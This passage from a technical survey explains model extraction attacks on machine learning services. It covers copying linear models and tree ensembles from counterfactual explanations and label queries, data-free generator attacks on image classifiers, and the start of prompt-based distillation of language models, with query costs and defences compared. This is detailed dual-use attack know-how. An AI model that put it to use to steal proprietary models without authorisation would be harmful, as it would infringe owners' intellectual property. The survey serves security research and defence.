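For a linear model with two classes, one pair is enough to copy the target's decisions exactly. The target in the earlier line-search example predicts the positive class when 3x1 + 4x2 − 2 is above zero. The copier sends (0, 0) and gets (0.27, 0.36), then sends that and gets (0.21, 0.28). The two replies differ by (0.06, 0.08), so the weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. Their midpoint, (0.24, 0.32), is on the boundary, so the constant is −2 when the weights are 3 and 4. Line search took about 20 queries to approximate the same answer.

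The calculation works only if the service returns the closest counterfactual in straight-line distance and places it the same distance past the boundary each time. Many services would add other conditions, such as leaving an applicant's age unchanged, and a single pair would then reveal nothing about the model's weight on age.

Wang and colleagues also tested DualCF on small neural networks. It gave the highest agreement when there were few queries, and its lead shrank as the number grew. However, their algorithm counts only the starting inputs as queries. If their graphs also count queries this way, DualCF made twice as many calls to the service as the other methods at each point.

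### One-sided counterfactuals

A bank may explain its refusals but not its approvals, since an approved applicant has little reason to ask for a counterfactual. The copier then can't make DualCF's second query. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that explaining only refusals also makes the shift worse, because every point known to be near the boundary is on the approved side.

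They solve this by changing the substitute's training instead of the queries. Its loss function treats counterfactuals as points close to the boundary rather than as typical approvals. This gave higher agreement than ordinary training on all four real datasets they tried, and it did not require the closest possible counterfactuals.

If they are the closest, each one reveals more than a point. The line from a query to its closest counterfactual meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, so the copier also learns which way the boundary faces there. When the approved region is convex, the copier can enclose it in flat surfaces, one per query. Dissanayake and Dutta proved that with n random queries and d features, the expected disagreement on uniformly drawn inputs shrinks at the rate

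n^(−2/(d − 1))

as n becomes large. With three features, doubling the queries halves the disagreement. With 11 features, halving it takes 32 times as many queries, and with 21 it takes 1,024 times as many. Curved boundaries in many dimensions therefore remain expensive to copy closely this way, whereas optimal counterfactuals can allow exact reconstruction of tree-based models.

### Transparency and secrecy

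Owners have good reasons to keep a model secret, but that secrecy also makes people ask for explanations. Aïvodji and colleagues cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which they say requires an explanation of the rationale behind automated decisions that significantly affect people. The duty they describe does not obviously require a gradient or the closest possible counterfactual, so a less revealing explanation might satisfy it.

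Some researchers have defended counterfactuals by arguing that each one shows only how a single decision depends on a few features. Wang and colleagues reply that the information adds up over many queries. Two queries are enough to extract a linear model, so the argument fails in that case. It is stronger for models with a curved decision boundary and many features, provided the service limits how many queries each customer can make.

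Making explanations less precise has not prevented copying well. Milli and colleagues tried SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image to produce a cleaner saliency map, but it barely hindered copying. When Oksuz and colleagues added random noise to LIME's limits, the copies improved, apparently because the noise made the queries more varied. Stronger noise could stop the attack, but it damaged the explanations more than the copying and sometimes produced impossible limits.

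A service could also return counterfactuals from deeper inside the approved region. Wang and colleagues raised the minimum confidence for a counterfactual from 0.6 to 0.9, with little effect on DualCF, which they attribute to neural networks becoming confident very close to the boundary. Even without this effect, DualCF should resist the measure, because moving both points of a pair the same distance farther from the boundary leaves their midpoint where it was. Honest applicants would also get advice to change more than they need to.

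These trade-offs are hard to measure because, as Milli and colleagues note, researchers haven't agreed on how to judge the quality of an explanation. An owner can count the queries someone needs to copy the model, but can't measure how much a vaguer explanation harms the people who rely on it.

*Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proposes watermarking explanations while keeping them useful, so that the owner can later recognise a model trained on them. This avoids much of the conflict with transparency, but it can't stop the copying. Aïvodji and colleagues add that watermarks do little against someone who uses the stolen model privately, because the owner can't test it.

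## Reconstructing random forests and boosted trees

Path-finding copies a single decision tree by recognising which leaf each input reached. This is much harder with an *ensemble*, a model that combines the outputs of many trees. In a *random forest*, each tree is trained on a different random sample of the training data, and the forest averages the trees' scores or takes a majority vote. In *gradient boosting*, training adds one tree at a time to reduce the remaining errors, and the model sums the outputs of all the trees.

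An input to a forest of 100 trees ends up in 100 leaves, one per tree, but the attacker normally sees only the combined answer. If raising only income changes the score from 0.71 to 0.72, at least one tree has an income threshold between the two incomes tried. The attacker can't tell which tree it is or what else that tree tests. Tramèr and colleagues suspected in 2016 that ensembles would resist copying, though they did not test this.

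### An ensemble as one large tree

A copier who only wants the same answers doesn't have to separate the trees. Suppose a boosted loan model adds up two trees with one question each. The income tree gives 0.6 if income is above 0.5 and −0.4 otherwise. The rent tree gives 0.3 if rent is at most 0.3 and −0.3 otherwise. There are four possible totals:

| | Rent up to 0.3 | Rent above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
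| Income up to 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Income above 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If one tree splits only on income and another only on rent, each at a single threshold, their outputs can add up to four totals. A single tree that splits on income and then on rent can return the same four totals. Any number of trees can be replaced by one tree in this way, because each threshold is a fixed value of one feature, and the thresholds together divide the input space into boxes. Within a box, every tree's output is constant, so the combined output is too.

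The number of boxes can be enormous. If the whole ensemble has s_i different thresholds on feature i, and there are m features, the number of boxes is

(s_1 + 1)(s_2 + 1)…(s_m + 1)

Ten features with 20 thresholds each give about 17 trillion.

Copying only the labels can be much easier. If the loan model approves everyone whose total is positive, the rent tree never affects the decision, and a tree with one question about income reproduces every decision exactly. In a large forest, many thresholds probably shift a few votes without changing the majority. A copy that leaves them out doesn't reproduce the scores or reveal the individual trees, but it can give the same label as the forest on every input.

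### Labels and leaf identifiers

Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that few researchers have studied how to copy even single trees. Chandrasekaran and colleagues include random forests among the models their label-only algorithms are meant to copy. In principle, an attacker could use their importance-weighted method for single trees, without changing it, on a forest. Their query counts for single trees don't show how many queries a forest would take. It would probably take more, because the method needs more queries when leaves are small, and combining a forest's trees into one can produce a great many small leaves.

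Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that Google and Microsoft return the exact leaf for random forests. If a service named the leaf reached in every tree, path-finding could tell the trees apart, and each query would help to copy all of them at once. Ensembles are therefore hard to copy only if the service returns just the combined answer.

### The Tree Reconstruction Attack

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, showed how to copy forests exactly using counterfactual explanations. Training a substitute on counterfactuals can also copy a forest, but it doesn't guarantee an exact match. Dissanayake and Dutta's proven guarantee for counterfactuals doesn't apply to trees, because tree outputs jump instead of changing gradually.

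The *Tree Reconstruction Attack*, or TRA, makes strong assumptions about the service. The copier must be able to specify a region, meaning a range of values for each feature, and get the nearest input within it that has a different label. TRA doesn't need confidence scores or leaf identifiers. The copier keeps a list of regions, which at first contains only the whole input space, and repeats four steps:

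1. Take a region from the list and send its centre to the target.
2. Ask for the nearest counterfactual inside the region.
3. If there is one, note which features differ from the centre. Split the region at the counterfactual's value for each of these features, and add the pieces to the list.
4. If there is none, the whole region has the same label as its centre, so record that label.

In the paper's example, the inputs have two features, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. The copier starts at the centre, (0.5, 0.5), and gets the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4). Only x2 has changed, so the copier splits the square at x2 = 0.4. The upper part has its centre at (0.5, 0.7), and the nearest counterfactual there shows a boundary at x1 = 0.7, so the copier splits that part again.

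If these were the only two boundaries, the search would take five queries. Two would each find a split, and the other three would each find a region with a single label. When the list is empty, the single-label regions cover the whole input space, so the copy is exact.

Each counterfactual immediately gives the copier a threshold, whereas a line search takes about 17 queries to locate one to within 0.00001. The copier also avoids thresholds that never affect the label, because a counterfactual always has a different label from its query.

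The copier can stop early and still have a usable model, because after each split the piece containing the centre provisionally gets the centre's label and the piece containing the counterfactual gets the counterfactual's label. Khouna and colleagues explore the regions in the order they find them, which improves the copy evenly across the input space. Another order could give a better partial copy, but the total number of queries would be the same.

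### The worst case and the competitive ratio

TRA can take more queries than necessary if it finds the thresholds in an unhelpful order. Suppose a bank refers all applicants with a rent above 0.8 to a human. It approves the rest if their income is above 0.6 and refuses them otherwise. A tree that tests rent first needs two splits and has three leaves.

The income threshold is closer to the centre, (0.5, 0.5), so TRA splits on income first. Both halves still contain the rent threshold, so the copier has to find it twice. The search takes seven queries, three that find a split and four that find none. Splitting on rent first would have taken five.

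In the worst case, the copier has to split the space into every box of the grid. This takes one query per box, plus one for each split along the way, which gives

2(s_1 + 1)(s_2 + 1)…(s_m + 1) − 1

queries. Two features with two thresholds each make nine boxes and take up to 17 queries. Ten features with two thresholds each make 59,049 boxes and take up to 118,097.

To judge how efficient this is, Khouna and colleagues use *competitive analysis*, a technique for studying algorithms that have to make decisions before they have all the information. They compare TRA with an ideal copier who already knows the model and only has to use queries to confirm it. With n thresholds in total, they find that the ideal copier needs at least 2n + 1 queries. The competitive ratio is TRA's worst-case number of queries divided by this minimum:

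(2(s_1 + 1)(s_2 + 1)…(s_m + 1) − 1) / (2n + 1)

For two features with two thresholds each, the ratio is 17/9, or about 1.9. For ten such features, it is 118,097/41, or about 2,880. In the bank example, it is 7/5.

A high ratio means that the copier's lack of knowledge can greatly multiply the number of queries it needs. It doesn't mean that every model with those thresholds takes many queries to copy. If the labels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, even the ideal copier needs a query in every square, so the number of queries is high but the ratio is much lower. The ratio is highest for simple trees whose thresholds are in the most misleading places.

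In their NeurIPS slides, Khouna and colleagues divide by n + 1 instead of 2n + 1, which changes the two ratios to 3.4 and about 5,600. They probably use n + 1 because a copier who already knows the thresholds needs queries only to check the n + 1 leaves.

They also prove that no method based purely on splitting regions in this way can have a better worst-case ratio, no matter where in each region it sends its queries. A different kind of search might do better.

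### Tests on trees and forests

Khouna and colleagues tested TRA on single trees for six tasks, including predicting income, reoffending and credit card default. For each task, they trained trees with eight depth settings and five random seeds, then measured fidelity on 3,000 uniformly random inputs. TRA copied the trees perfectly, usually with orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding.

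The comparison is somewhat uneven because path-finding had leaf identifiers but no counterfactuals. TRA's advantage was smaller on large trees for the income and student performance data, which have the most features (41 and 43). This is consistent with the worst-case formula, in which the number of boxes multiplies with each additional feature.

The forest experiments used only COMPAS, a set of records for predicting reoffending, with five features. The table gives the average number of queries TRA needed for a perfect copy. The heuristic in the last column finds counterfactuals on the boundary, but not necessarily the nearest ones.

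| Trees in the forest | Nodes in the forest | Queries, nearest counterfactuals | Queries, heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 138.8 | 140.0 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 147.6 | 149.2 |
| 75 | 5,691 or 7,317 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| 100 | 6,855 or 18,369 | 129.6 | 130.4 |

The paper gives two different node counts for each of the two largest forests.

If each region takes one query, as in the paper's formulas, 148 queries correspond to a tree with about 148 nodes, roughly half of them leaves. A forest with more than 9,000 nodes therefore made the same decisions as a tree about a sixtieth of its size. Khouna and colleagues attribute this to redundancy between the trees and cite work by Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer on merging a forest into one compact tree.

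They estimate that the number of queries grows with the number of nodes to the power of 0.38, so doubling the number of nodes would require about 30% more queries. This doesn't establish that TRA scales well in general. All the forests used the same five features, and a forest with dozens of continuous features could have a far more complicated boundary. The forests with 75 trees also took fewer queries than those with 25.

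For comparison, Khouna and colleagues trained substitute forests on counterfactuals, using both DualCF and the simpler method of Aïvodji and colleagues. After 3,000 queries, the substitutes agreed with their targets on 98% to 100% of inputs. Khouna and colleagues fixed the number of queries at 3,000 to give the substitutes time to converge, so fewer may have been enough. TRA still had higher fidelity at equal numbers of queries, but the final difference was small, so its main advantages are that it needs fewer queries and guarantees an exact copy.

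For both of the other methods, trees and forests made better substitutes than neural networks, presumably because their boundaries have the same shape as the target's. Knowing the target's exact training settings, such as its maximum depth, didn't help, and copying them sometimes slowed the substitute's progress.

In theory, TRA also works on boosted trees, because their decision boundaries also consist of flat pieces at fixed feature values. Khouna and colleagues tested only single trees and random forests, so their experiments don't show how many queries a boosted model would take. *SoK* describes an attack by Kuppa and Le-Khac on boosted trees and neural networks for security data. Their substitute models did better when trained with counterfactuals than with predictions alone, but they are approximate copies.

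### How exact the counterfactuals must be

TRA does not need the nearest counterfactual. The heuristic looks for an input in the region that has a different label, first in the target's training data and then among up to 1,000 random points. It then uses line search to move from that input towards the centre until it reaches the boundary. With this heuristic, TRA still copied the forests perfectly and used almost the same number of queries.

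It matters much more that the service finds a counterfactual whenever one exists. On the income data, the heuristic sometimes missed one, so TRA treated a region with two labels as if it had only one. The copies of those trees fell just short of perfect fidelity. DiCE, a tool for generating varied counterfactuals, often found none within a small region, so Khouna and colleagues did not use it with TRA.

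DiCE's counterfactuals were still usually better than the nearest ones for training substitutes, probably because they were more varied. An owner who switches to less exact counterfactuals could therefore hinder TRA but help someone who trains a substitute.

Finding the nearest counterfactual is also becoming easier. Khouna and colleagues used OCEAN, which solves an optimisation problem for each query. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) proposes computing the boxes that belong to each class in advance. The service can then return the nearest point in the closest box with the desired label, without solving a new problem each time. This would make exact counterfactuals more practical to offer and TRA's assumptions more realistic.

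Owners could instead return *robust* counterfactuals, which are far enough past the boundary that small changes don't reverse the decision. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) studied this for linear models. One ordinary counterfactual is enough to recover a linear model if the service measures straight-line distance. If the service adds up the changes to each feature instead, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of features, and robust counterfactuals double that number.

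Their results don't cover trees, but a TRA copier could correct for the safety margin with a line search back to the boundary. At 17 label queries per threshold, this would add about 1,250 queries for the forest with 50 trees. The margin could also hide some regions completely. If a box is too narrow to contain a point with the required margin on every side, the service would never return a counterfactual inside it.

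Choosing the region may be the easiest part of the attack to prevent. A service may let customers hold some features fixed, but it doesn't have to accept an arbitrary range for every feature. Khouna and colleagues' slides list region restrictions among the possible defences. If the copier can't choose the region, the nearest counterfactual might lie outside the region being explored. It would then show only that every closer point has the same label as the centre. With straight-line distance, those points form a ball, which can't exactly fill a box, so the copier could only approximate the box near its corners.

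### Searching with labels alone

The heuristic also suggests a way to run TRA without a counterfactual service. The copier could use collected data in place of the target's training data, send the random points to the target, and look for one that gets a different label. A line search would then find the threshold.

This would take far more queries. To decide that a region has only one label, the copier would have to send all 1,000 random points and get the same answer each time. The 50-tree forest has about 74 such regions, so checking them would take about 74,000 queries instead of 74. At Google's 2016 minimum price, that would have cost $37. The copy could also contain mistakes, because a box that fills a thousandth of a region has a 37% chance of containing none of the 1,000 points.

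## Generating inputs for deep networks without a seed set

A copier can learn a good deal about a forest with five features from a thousand random points, but a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and choosing them at random produces an image that looks like static. When Kariyappa and colleagues queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with noise, the substitute reached 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. A copier with no realistic images can instead train a second network, called a *generator*, to construct the queries.

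The generator turns a short list of random numbers into an image. It starts out producing meaningless patterns, and the copier then alternates between two kinds of training:

1. The generator makes a batch of images. The copier measures how much the target and the substitute disagree on them, and adjusts the generator to increase the disagreement.
2. The generator makes new images. The copier gets the target's answers and adjusts the substitute to reduce the disagreement.

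In symbols, the objective is

min over S, max over G, of the average of L(T(G(z)), S(G(z)))

where T is the target, S the substitute, G the generator, z the random numbers, and L a loss that measures disagreement. Images on which the two models already agree teach the substitute little. Once the substitute has corrected one kind of mistake, the generator has to find another.

This resembles a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which a generator learns to imitate real images by competing with a second network. Here the generator has no real images to imitate, and its queries usually don't look like anything recognizable. The idea comes from data-free distillation, which owners use to compress a model whose training data they no longer have. Unlike an owner, a copier can't compute the model's gradients.

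### Estimating the missing gradient

To improve the generator, the copier needs to know how the disagreement changes with each pixel and how each pixel changes with the generator's parameters. The copier can compute the second exactly, but the first depends on the target. Two independently developed methods estimate the first from nearby queries. They are MAZE (Kariyappa and colleagues, 2020) and DFME (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020, *Data-Free Model Extraction*).

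The copier queries an image x, nudges it by a tiny amount ε in a random direction u, and queries it again. The change in disagreement gives the slope in that direction. With m directions, the estimate is

(1/m) Σᵢ d · [L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)] / ε · uᵢ

where d is the number of pixel values and each uᵢ has length 1.

Suppose an input has two features and the true gradient is (3, 1). In the direction (0.6, 0.8), the slope is 2.6, so the estimate is 2 × 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16). In the direction (0.8, −0.6), the slope is 1.8, so the estimate is (2.88, −2.16). Each estimate is poor, but their average is exactly (3, 1). An exact estimate for a CIFAR-10 image would take 3,072 perpendicular directions, but MAZE uses ten and DFME uses one.

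With a batch of B images, one round costs

B × (N_G(m + 1) + N_S)

queries, where N_G and N_S are the numbers of training steps for the generator and the substitute. MAZE uses 128 images, one generator step and five substitute steps, which makes 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries. More than two thirds of them only help to train the generator. With DFME's single direction, that share falls to two sevenths.

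One direction is enough because the estimate, however rough, always points towards more disagreement. When Truong and colleagues reversed the estimate at random half of the time, the substitute never got past 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Without the reversals, it reached 85% after about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten. Kariyappa and colleagues, however, found that using fewer than ten directions lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, though it helped on simpler images. They also found that giving the generator the target's true gradient raised accuracy by 3.8% on average at reduced query budgets and made almost no difference at 30 million queries.

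A service that returns gradients as explanations removes the need for an estimate, which is the case that *MEGEX* (2021) studies.

### The first copies

Truong and colleagues also changed how the copier measures disagreement. MAZE uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Its gradient shrinks as the substitute approaches the target, which leaves the generator with little to learn from. DFME instead adds up the absolute differences between the two models' logits.

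The target returns probabilities, so the copier has to recover the logits first. Suppose the logits are 2, 0 and −2. The target turns them into probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, whose logarithms are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. Subtracting their average, −2.14, from each gives back 2, 0 and −2. This works because the logits averaged almost exactly zero in the trained networks tested. With the new loss, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 76.7% to 88.1%. Without the subtraction, accuracy was only 73.2%.

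The table gives the accuracy of the substitutes and their targets, in per cent.

| Data | Method | Queries | Substitute | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MAZE | 30 million | 82.9 | 91.0 |
| Traffic signs | MAZE | 30 million | 88.3 | 97.4 |
| House numbers | MAZE | 30 million | 94.3 | 95.3 |
| House numbers | DFME | 2 million | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | MAZE | 30 million | 89.9 | 92.3 |
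| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 20 million | 88.1 | 95.5 |

House numbers are an easy case, since Truong and colleagues got 84% there from random noise.

Truong and colleagues could not reproduce MAZE's result on CIFAR-10. Their version reached 45.6% accuracy, and Kariyappa and colleagues had declined to share their code. Truong and colleagues warn that accuracy can depend heavily on the training settings, and their query counts exclude the queries used to find good settings.

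Two additions to MAZE made better use of queries. The first, *experience replay*, retrains the substitute on earlier queries so that it doesn't forget the target's answers to them, and it raised accuracy by 7.3% on average. The second uses about 100 real examples to guide the generator, so the attack is no longer data-free. With it, the substitutes reached 97% to 100% of their targets' accuracy using 2 to 24 times fewer queries.

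### Two substitutes and labels alone

With label-only access, a tiny change to an input almost never changes the target's answer, so the copier learns nothing about the target's gradient. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu avoided this problem in 2022 with DFMS, which trains the generator without querying the target. The generator learns to imitate artificial pictures of random shapes on coloured backgrounds, while another loss keeps the predicted classes balanced. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) objects that a method that uses such a dataset isn't truly data-free.

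*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) uses disagreement between two substitutes instead of between a substitute and the target. The copier trains both substitutes on the same queries and answers, starting from different random parameters, and trains the generator to produce images on which they disagree. If one substitute predicts "cat" and the other "dog", at least one must differ from the target, and the target's answer will correct it. The copier owns both substitutes and can compute their gradients exactly, so it can use every query to train them.

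The weakness is that the two substitutes may give the same wrong answer for some inputs, and training then does not push the generator toward those inputs. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the method could get stuck this way, but report that it did not in their experiments.

The table shows the accuracy of the copies. The targets were about 95.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 78% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes.

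| Data | Answers | Queries | DFMS | DisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scores | 20 million | 91.2 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels | 8 million | 84.5 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scores | 10 million | not reported | 69.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Labels | 10 million | 43.6 | 62.0 |

Some of DisGUIDE's lead may come from its final copy, which adds up the scores of both substitutes, since averaging two models often improves accuracy by itself. Averaging is a less likely explanation for the saving in queries. With confidence scores, DisGUIDE matched DFME's 88.1% accuracy after about 3.1 million queries instead of 20 million. At Google's 2016 minimum price, those queries would cost roughly $1,600 instead of $10,000.

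Later work has tried to make training steadier. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) reports that its method reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 2 million queries and then improved gradually, while DisGUIDE's accuracy rose more slowly and fluctuated. These fluctuations matter because an attacker without real images has no test set and can't tell when to stop training. MAZE and DisGUIDE were still reference methods in 2026, when *FlowGuard* discussed both as threats to systems that detect intrusions into energy networks.

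### Spreading queries along the boundary

Millions of queries are expensive and easy to notice, so Pei, Lyu and colleagues designed QEDG, a label-only method for budgets of thousands of queries (*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing in Hard Label*, 2024). They argue that many earlier generators produce images that the substitute already classifies with high confidence. The target often gives those images the same label, so the queries are wasted.

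QEDG trains its generator on the sum of three losses:

L_G = L_class + α·L_harmony + β·L_diversity

The first loss makes the substitute assign each image to a chosen class. The second loss is the variance of the substitute's scores across the classes, which falls as the image approaches the boundary. With three classes, scores of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have a variance of 0.16, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have a variance of about 0.002. But the variance is lowest where all the classes meet, so this loss alone would concentrate the queries there. The third loss pushes images of the same class apart, which spreads them along the boundary.

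The copier also gets extra training data from the target's answers. If the target and the substitute agree on an image, the copier flips or rotates it and keeps the label, assuming the image is far enough from the target's decision boundary that the change won't alter the label.

The table compares QEDG's accuracy with that of the best rival Pei and colleagues tested on each dataset.

| Data | QEDG, queries | Accuracy | Best rival, queries | Accuracy |
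|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5,000 | 80.2 | 20,000 | 64.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5,000 | 55.0 | 20,000 | 47.0 |
| House numbers | 30,000 | 66.6 | 50,000 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 43.9 | 50,000 | 39.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200,000 | 22.3 | 2 million | 20.2 |

For digits, the generator roughly makes up for the missing seeds. Papernot and colleagues' substitute for the MetaMind model reached 80.36% accuracy after about 2,400 queries, starting from 150 real digits. QEDG copies photo classifiers poorly. Its 43.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is half of what DisGUIDE achieved from labels, though DisGUIDE used over 250 times as many queries.

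The comparison is also weak evidence of how well the rival methods perform at their intended query budgets. DFME reached 12.35% on CIFAR-10 with 250,000 queries, but Truong and colleagues designed it for confidence scores and gave it 20 million.

Variety mattered more than closeness to the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the diversity loss alone gave 40.8% accuracy and the harmony loss alone 23.1%. Adding the harmony loss to the other two components raised accuracy by only about two percentage points.

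Pei and colleagues also measured how well adversarial examples transferred. On CIFAR-100, examples from all six methods changed the target's prediction 87% to 93% of the time, although none of the substitutes was more than 22.3% accurate. Such similar rates suggest that the perturbations, which could change each pixel by up to an eighth of its range, were large enough to cause errors almost regardless of which substitute was used. When the examples had to produce a particular wrong class, no method succeeded more than 13% of the time.

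### Photographs from other collections

A generator's usefulness depends on what data the copier could have collected instead. Before building their own generator, Truong and colleagues tested this by querying a CIFAR-10 classifier, which had 95.5% accuracy, with images from three other datasets. Photographs from CIFAR-100 produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy, better than the 88.1% they later achieved with their generator. House numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits 37.2%.

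Kariyappa and colleagues' experiments show the same dependence. With CIFAR-10 photographs as queries, a traffic-sign substitute reached 89.9%, slightly above MAZE's 88.3%, although CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images and MAZE used 30 million queries. But with handwritten digits as queries, a substitute for the clothing classifier reached 47.3%, far below MAZE's 82.9%.

In *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim for collected images. Their method, E3, draws its queries from ImageNet, a public collection of over a million labelled photographs. A language model compares the names of ImageNet's classes with those of the target's classes, and the copier takes more images from the classes with similar names. The copier queries the target only after selecting all the images.

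With 100,000 queries, E3's copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 94.37% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues claim an improvement of over 50 percentage points because their own run of DFME reached 40.61% with 20 million queries. But Truong and colleagues had reported 88.1% for DFME with the same number of queries, and DisGUIDE reached 94.0%. Compared with these published figures, E3 is between zero and about six points more accurate, though the targets differed somewhat. This is the second time that researchers have rerun a generator-based method and got less than half its published margin over random guessing, which fits Truong and colleagues' warning about settings.

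The difference in query count is much more convincing, since E3 used 1/200 as many queries as DFME or DisGUIDE. On CIFAR-100, E3 reached 72.3% with 100,000 queries, while DisGUIDE reached 69.5% with 10 million.

Some of this comes from how E3 trains its substitute rather than from using real photographs. For example, E3 softens the target's scores. If the target returns 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the copier can take the logarithms, divide them by 10 and convert them back to probabilities of roughly 0.44, 0.29 and 0.26. The substitute then learns more from the order of the unlikely classes. A copier could do the same with the target's answers to generated images. Marich, an earlier method that also selects public images, reached 90.7% with 100,000 queries, which gives a rough idea of what the photographs contribute without E3's changes.

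Selecting photographs by name made the copy only 0.37 percentage points more accurate than using random ImageNet photographs. ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, the subjects of CIFAR-10, so almost any sample of it makes a good set of queries. The result may not hold for a target trained on a kind of data that public collections lack.

### Images from a pretrained generator

Zhu and colleagues call their method data-free because it uses no images from the target's own task. *DeepTracer*'s classification would put it with methods that query public data. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of how researchers design and evaluate these attacks, finds that the literature uses "data-free" in two senses. Some researchers apply it to attacks that involve no real data at any stage, and others to attacks that use real data but not to train the substitute.

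The distinction matters most for pretrained image generators such as *diffusion models*. A diffusion model learns from a large collection of images to which its developers have added noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in small steps. The copier can use such a generator to make realistic queries without collecting any data, but the realism comes from the photographs that someone else collected to train the generator. The review still classifies these attacks as data-free, but notes that they use outside data implicitly.

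*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) uses diffusion-generated images to copy CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers. The attacker sends each image to the target once, keeps only the predicted label, and trains the substitute only on these labelled images. MAZE and DisGUIDE have to query the target throughout training because their generators depend on substitutes that are still learning. A single pass avoids this, but, as with a collected dataset, the attacker can't aim later queries at the substitute's mistakes.

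### The target as a labeller

If realistic images are so useful, the target's answers may contribute less than they seem to. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* by giving the copier a random share of the target's training data and varying its size. They call such data *in-distribution*, meaning it comes from the same source as the inputs the target was built for. The targets were a CIFAR-10 classifier and a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

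In the first experiment, the copier sent only this data. With 5,000 photographs, 10% of the data, the CIFAR-10 substitute reached 79.21% accuracy. With half, it reached 92.09%, compared with the target's 95.54%. The language substitutes reached 77.85% and 81.94%, compared with 83.64% for their target.

Shafran and colleagues then let the copier add other queries, including noise, images of house numbers, CIFAR-100 photographs and 20 million images from DFME's generator. The added queries improved a copier with 1% of the CIFAR-10 data by up to 50%, and one with half of the data by at most 1.4%.

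In the next experiment, which gave the paper its title, Shafran and colleagues trained substitutes on the same in-distribution inputs with three kinds of answers: the target's confidence scores, its labels, and the true labels from the original dataset. All three gave nearly the same accuracy and took about the same time to learn, so the target served the same purpose as a human labeling the images. Its scores helped more than its labels only when the copier had little real data and the other queries looked very different from that data.

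Shafran and colleagues also asked why unrealistic queries work at all. A linear target's boundary is straight across the whole input space, so even unrealistic inputs help to locate it. If the boundary bends outside the realistic region, queries there reveal less about where it lies inside that region. The researchers created this situation by altering the target to return consistent but false answers whenever its confidence was low. The extra queries, including DFME's, then became much less useful. In some cases, the substitutes were no better, or even worse, than if the copier had sent only the real data.

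Ordinary targets don't behave like this altered one. DisGUIDE's 94% shows that an ordinary network's answers to meaningless images can reveal much about how it classifies real ones. The experiment shows what generated queries depend on, but it doesn't show that they fail in normal conditions.

Whether synthetic queries cost less than labelling real images depends on how many the attack needs. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images costs $2,000 to $2,400, so DFME's 20 million queries would be cheaper only at under 0.012 cents each. Google's minimum price in 2016 was four times that. At Google's price, DisGUIDE's 3.1 million queries would have cost less than labelling, though for a copy with 88.1% accuracy. Shafran and colleagues contrast DFME with a copier who sends only 3,000 real images and could pay up to 80 cents per answer before exceeding the labelling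 cost. But that copy would be much less accurate, since even 5,000 images gave only 79%.

For someone who wants a working image classifier, the evidence still favours collecting images over generating them. Those 5,000 real photographs produced a far better CIFAR-10 copy than QEDG's 30,000 generated images, and CIFAR-100 photographs did better than DFME's 20 million. Generated queries make more sense when no similar images are available and queries cost almost nothing, for example because the target runs on a device the copier owns. Truong and colleagues developed their method for rare data, but they and most others have tested on digits, clothing and everyday objects, for which similar images are easy to find.

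Shafran and colleagues measured accuracy, not fidelity. Training on true labels can produce an equally accurate classifier, but those labels contain no information about the target's mistakes, so a copier who wants to find those mistakes still needs the target's answers.

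## Expanding prompt sets for language models

An attacker copying a language model can prompt the target model to write new queries, because a request for new questions is itself an ordinary prompt. A few hand-written tasks serve as the seed set. An image generator, by contrast, has to learn which pixels make a useful query.

The copier collects prompts and the target model's answers, then uses them to *fine-tune* (further train) another already trained model, the substitute. This only imitates the target's answers, whereas attacks on a language model's final layer recover some of its parameters. Developers call this imitation *distillation* and the target the "teacher". Two good answers to the same prompt may share few words, so fidelity has no measure as simple as counting matching labels. Researchers mostly judge the quality of the substitute's answers instead.

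### From 175 tasks to 52,000

The basic recipe comes from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which was not an attempt to copy anyone's model. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could continue a text but rarely followed instructions, and the researchers wanted to train it to do so on examples it had written itself. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and a worked example, then repeated four steps:

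1. Pick eight instructions, six from the hand-written tasks and two that the model wrote earlier, and prompt the model to write new ones.
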